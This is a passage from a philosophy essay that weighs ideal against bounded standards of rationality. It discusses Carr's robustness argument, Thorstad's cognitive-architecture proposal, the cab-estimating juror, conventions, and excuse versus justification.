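Carr observes that people who use bounded standards allow for limited memory, computing power and speed, but not for prejudice, unreliable rules of thumb, delusions or overconfidence about one's own driving. One possible explanation is that they allow for limits that are universal. But overconfidence may be as universal as poor memory, and if one person could see Lagrange's theorem at a glance, that would not make the rest of us irrational. Another possible explanation is that they criticize people only for what those people could improve, but people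 can also improve their memory and logic with practice. The two explanations also conflict over the juror's tiredness, which is universal but easy to cure.

Thorstad proposes holding fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, the constant features of its mind. This proposal relies on a distinction that cognitive scientists already use, and it sorts most of Carr's examples correctly. Limited speed and storage are architectural, but overconfidence and forgetting a partner's birthday are not. Thorstad also counts an agent's surroundings as a limit, which covers the missing calculator.

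He adds that the line does not have to be sharp. Most philosophers distinguish ignorance that is a person's own fault from ignorance that is not, without being sure where one ends and the other begins. This seems right, because a blurred boundary makes some cases hard to classify, but that does not mean we could have put it anywhere.

The juror is a harder case for Thorstad than Carr's list is. Her tiredness is temporary, so it is not part of her architecture, and under his proposal he would evaluate her as if she were rested. But he holds architecture fixed because people cannot change it at the moment of choice, and she cannot become rested or take a course in probability at that moment either. His reason therefore supports holding fixed everything she cannot change in time. We could do this and evaluate her earlier choices separately, for example by asking whether she should have requested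 a break. She is still at fault on this approach if a tired and untrained person could have thought of the Green cabs. Whether such a person could have done so is a question for psychology, not a matter of convention.

Carr could reply that the choice between the two lists is arbitrary, but a defender of bounded standards can avoid choosing by stating the limits as part of each claim. "Given her architecture, she ought to have imagined 100 cabs" and "given her state that evening, she ought to have answered something below 0.8" can both be true in every context. Ordinary speakers do much the same when, as Carr notes, they call a belief rational given the believer's delusion. Bounded optimality already states the limits in this way, since it specifies the machine.

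A standard can depend on which cognitive limits we hold fixed without being conventional. The boiling point of water also depends on a setting, the pressure, and no pressure is privileged, yet the fact that water boils at about 70°C on the summit of Everest is not a convention. The case in which we hold no limits fixed is easy to pick out, but that does not make the others conventional.

### Where the conventions come from

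Thorstad replies to premise 4 that the conventions come from Dogramaci's theory, not from the limits. We can accept that limits matter and still judge a way of thinking by a different standard, such as its accuracy, its coherence or the good it does, none of which depends on what a community has agreed. Carr accepts something close to this, noting that a ranking of methods by how well they lead to the truth, given our limits, would not be conventional. Carr's own ranking, however, is meant to capture how people actually evaluate one another.

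Thorstad thinks conventions would also fit bounded rationality badly. Theories of bounded rationality require rules that vary with each person's abilities, and a community would find it hard to coordinate on such rules. For example, someone who can think longer and harder than other people may have reason to do so. And it can take a laboratory experiment to find out which heuristic a person used, so other people are in no position to enforce rules about it.

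Premise 4 is therefore a problem for some bounded standards, but not for bounded optimality or resource rationality. It may also be a problem for the ideal. The quokka example does not depend on memory or speed, since two agents with unlimited computing power could still need different numbers of quokkas. Coherence does not determine which of them is right. Carr acknowledges that if convention selects the correct starting credences, theories that require particular ones may belong partly to non-ideal epistemology. The clearly robust part of the ideal leaves the starting credences open, so a perfectly coherent conspiracy theorist satisfies it.

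### What robustness is worth

If Carr is right that bounded standards are not robust, it does not follow that they lack authority, and Carr does not regard their lack of robustness as an objection to them. Driving on the left, for example, is a pure convention, but a driver in London who ignores it is seriously at fault.

A convention needs a reason behind it to be more than formally normative. Tomat (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between the Normative and the Descriptive*, reports an example from Markus Knauff and Wolfgang Spohn about red lights. The existence of a rule about red lights does not settle whether we should stop at them. We should stop because people get hurt when drivers do not coordinate. Conventions about reasoning could similarly get their authority from the value of being able to trust one another.

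In the picture that Carr uses, the ideal rules also need a justification, because rationality is valuable only because it leads to accurate beliefs. Full coherence and the trick with 100 cabs are then valuable for the same reason, but they assume different things about the agent.

Dependence on context is not unique to limited agents either. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an online discussion of Thorstad's book *Inquiry under Bounds*. In that discussion, Jeremy Shipley says he thinks that only evidence can count in favour of a belief, but that practical and moral reasons can affect how much evidence is enough to justify it. People in a physics seminar can take the uniformity of nature for granted more readily than people in an epistemology seminar can. If Shipley is right, ordinary judgments that a belief is justified depend on features of the setting that are unrelated to the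 agent's memory or speed.

Carr argues against giving up the ideal and relying on conventions alone. If the conventions are meant to help us reach the truth, people with fewer limits would do better with different ones. For example, if we could choose never to forget, a convention that sometimes forbade forgetting would be better. For a mind with no limits, the best rules are those of the ideal. This is a good argument that the ideal and bounded standards share a purpose, but a weaker one that the ideal is more basic, because it starts with a standard for limited agents and reaches the ideal by removing the limits.

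*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, goes further and argues that idealized epistemology cannot supply robust norms by itself, because we have to confirm that its central results also hold in other contexts. It also argues that we need the frameworks of non-ideal epistemology to capture the fundamental nature of epistemic norms.

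"Robust" here seems closer to its meaning in science, where a robust result survives changes in the assumptions. Carr compares ideal epistemology with physicists' use of frictionless planes, which helps the reply. Someone who had studied only frictionless planes might think that a sliding block never slows down, and would have to add friction to find out which results hold more generally. Similarly, an agent who can change all its credences can always replace incoherent ones with coherent ones that are sure to be more accurate. But an incoherent pair of credences was the most accurate available to the farmer who could not lower his credence in a dry day.

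This casts doubt on the first premise, that freedom from convention and context is a test of what is fundamental. It does not refute Carr's conclusion about which evaluations are robust in Carr's sense, because a norm that holds only for unlimited agents could still be free of convention.

### "Ought" in ordinary action

What people ought to do with their bodies also depends on what they can do. Suppose that a runner who has just finished a marathon sees a child fall into a river. How fast she ought to run depends on whether we hold fixed the length of her legs, her training, her exhaustion or her dislike of cold water. Only some of these limits excuse her, but the line is blurred, and people may draw it in different places. If that prevents an evaluation from being robust, the only robust "ought" of action ignores strength and speed altogether, and the runner ought to reach the child instantly.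 Few people would consider that the fundamental standard for action.

Carr argues that ethics and traditional evaluations of belief treat individual limits differently. In ethics, everyone agrees that the relevant "can" varies from person to person. In Carr's example, Jeff Bezos has a moral obligation to give $123 billion to charity, and the rest of us do not because we cannot. Traditional evaluations of belief do not adjust for one person's biases or delusions, and Carr takes this as a sign that the limits they do allow for are arbitrary.

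The contrast is not an objection to Thorstad's kind of standard, which does vary with individual ability. But letting a standard vary between individuals does not solve the problem in ethics, because we still have to decide whether to hold Professor Procrastinate's laziness fixed when we ask whether he ought to accept the review.

If ordinary obligations are not robust either, then a standard can have serious authority without being robust. If instead the correct moral theory privileges certain abilities, whether or not we know which, then the correct theory of bounded rationality might do the same. To give standards for thinking a lower status than obligations to act, Carr would need to explain why only moral theory can privilege some abilities over others.

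### When a bounded standard is more valid

Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues ask whether bounded rationality is normatively less valid than unbounded rationality. They find that the answer depends on whether each model tests agents for consistency or for performance:

| Unbounded model | Bounded model | Which is more valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests consistency | Tests consistency, less strictly | The unbounded model, if all its requirements are valid |
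| Tests consistency | Tests consistency, less strictly | Possibly the bounded model, if some of the unbounded model's requirements are not valid |
| Tests consistency | Tests performance | Sometimes the bounded model, if its methods perform better than full consistency |

Their example of a less strict test comes from the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, who model people as choosing a category first and then an option within it. Suppose a diner on a street with one French and one Mexican restaurant chooses the French one. When a second Mexican restaurant opens, she chooses Mexican food because it now offers more choice, and then picks the first Mexican restaurant over the new one. This violates a standard axiom, which says that someone who has chosen A when B was available must not choose B when A is available.

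Manzini and Mariotti's weaker axiom permits the diner's change of mind, but if yet another restaurant opened and she went back to the French one, she would violate the weaker axiom too. If the standard axiom is a valid requirement, the weaker one permits a real fault. The weaker one is the better norm if the standard axiom is not valid, perhaps because a second Mexican restaurant is a sensible reason to focus on Mexican food.

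A weaker set of requirements does not always tolerate more mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Robinson arithmetic, which leaves out mathematical induction. It is too weak to prove that a + b always equals b + a, but it still gives 42 as the only answer to 27 + 15.

The comparison matters most for logical omniscience. Hacking's standard, unlike full coherence, does not require the contestant to be certain of the factors of 82,717. If rationality requires that certainty, Hacking's standard is less valid than full coherence; if it does not, Hacking's standard may be more valid. Under Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues' scheme, the comparison therefore depends on whether rationality requires that certainty, and we need other arguments to decide this.

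The car shopper whose rule sometimes leads in a circle but usually finds better cars illustrates the last row. No row in the scheme also uses the unbounded model to test performance. A defender of the ideal could add one, since an agent without limits would perform at least as well as any other. But a shopper with ten minutes to spare would do badly using that agent's methods.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

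The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that Kahneman and Tversky treated every bias as an error, although some biases help people make accurate judgments. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky replied that the dispute was only about terminology. Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop later argued that rhetoric on both sides hid broad agreement. Wheeler thinks the disagreements are real but that ambiguous words obscure them.

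He distinguishes seven meanings of "rationality", including coherence, beliefs that fit one's experience, worthwhile aims, good methods for resolving doubt, and behaviour that suits a creature's needs, which even bees can display. He says a baker could call a bread recipe with equal parts of salt and flour irrational, but bakers just call it inedible, so they have no disagreement with Bayesians. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and David Over, whom Tomat discusses, gave two of the meanings separate names. A person can have rationality1, which is thinking or acting in a way that generally achieves one's goals, without rationality2, which is having a reason that conforms to a normative theory, and vice versa.

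We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by describing the juror without using "rational" or "normative". All sides could agree that 0.8 is much too high, that no human could have known the right answer instantly, that imagining 100 cabs would have helped, and that courts should teach jurors to do this. Whether we call that advice normative or prescriptive makes no difference to the defendant. Baron's usage and Thorstad's weak reading both include an ideal standard and a standard that people can meet, so much of their disagreement is about which standard should be called "normative".

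The strong reading differs from Baron's usage in substance as well as terminology. If rationality always depends on limits, someone who falls short of the ideal but does as well as those limits allow has violated no requirement, whereas they have violated one if the ideal applies to everyone.

### Whether an agent that does its best is at fault

Defenders of the ideal can say that such a person has an excuse rather than a justification. A guest who breaks a vase because someone pushed him has an excuse, since he did something regrettable but we do not blame him for it. A neighbour who breaks a window to rescue a child has a justification, because breaking it was the right thing to do. Boult (2017), in *Epistemic normativity and the justification-excuse distinction*, examines recent attempts to apply this distinction to belief, starting with Mikkel Gerken's charge that the appeal to excuses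 is ad hoc. The charge has some force here, because if defenders excuse every agent who is unable to meet the ideal, no case of inability could ever count against it.

An example in Schwarz's *DiPaolo on second best epistemology* is hard to explain with excuses. People who make mistakes should sometimes double-check a restaurant bill, just as the doctor needs a colleague to check a dose, although an infallible agent would be wasting its time. Suppose a diner gets the total wrong one time in ten, and a mistake costs £8 on average. If checking always finds the mistake and is as much of a nuisance as losing 50p, it is worth the trouble, because it saves 80p on average.

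A bounded standard for methods does more than excuse departures from the ideal. If checking the total were only an excusable departure, a diner who skipped it would be behaving better than one who checked, yet the diner who skips it is the one we can criticize. An excuse removes blame for violating a requirement, but the diner's fallibility creates a requirement to check that an infallible agent does not have. The ideal theory cannot easily account for this requirement, because a coherent diner is already certain of the total.

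It is less clear what to say about the answers that good methods produce. Thorstad imagines someone trying to identify a distant tree, whose beliefs make it 70 per cent likely to be a pine and 30 per cent likely to be a birch. A quick method is to let one example come to mind and give its name. People who do this will say "pine" 70 per cent of the time and "birch" 30 per cent of the time, so their chance of being right is

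0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Someone who always said "pine" would be right 70 per cent of the time, but they would have to search their memory more thoroughly to find out that pines are more likely. Going with the majority of three remembered examples, instead of relying on one, would raise their accuracy only to about 61 per cent, so one example is enough when little depends on the answer.

Suppose the example that comes to mind is a birch. On Simon's view, the answer "birch" is as rational as the process that produced it. Thorstad evaluates answers and methods separately. He allows that the answer may be irrational, but thinks this verdict is misleading by itself, because the person could have avoided the answer only by using a wasteful method. So even someone who thinks rationality depends on an agent's limits can agree with a defender of the ideal that the answer falls short.

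*Inquiry under Bounds* holds that an act is right only if it is the best one available given the agent's total evidence, so such failures are common. In the discussion on Syndicate, Z Quanbeck objects that this standard is far more demanding than coherence. A perfectly coherent person can spend every evening reading celebrity gossip, but if people ought to inquire into whatever would do the most good, that person is usually inquiring into the wrong thing. Most of us would then be irrational, even after every allowance for our limits. Quanbeck would add separate standards for finding the truth, serving one's own interests and achieving one's goals, so that people could be rational by some of them. Alexandra Peláez similarly says that someone can investigate a conspiracy theory well even if the investigation is a waste of time.

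Thorstad accepts that people will often act wrongly when they have many options that are hard to compare, but replies that any theory that requires choosing the best option has this result. People can often find a good option even when they cannot identify the best, and if rightness and rationality come in degrees, choosing it is fairly right and fairly rational. He doubts that extra standards would make things easier, since working out what best serves one's own interests can be just as hard. Extra standards might also require greater sacrifices. For example, a standard concerned only with learning could require everyone to imitate the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth.

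An agent can therefore do its best and still choose wrongly, even by a standard that allows for limits. Whether the agent is at fault depends on whether it had a way to do better other than by luck. The juror probably did, because she had heard that most cabs in the city were Green, and it takes no training to wonder whether that matters. If someone explains the puzzle to her afterwards, she can reasonably think that she should have noticed. The contestant with ten seconds had no method that would reliably have found 181 and 457. The contestant can later agree that this was the right thing to say without accepting criticism for not having said it.
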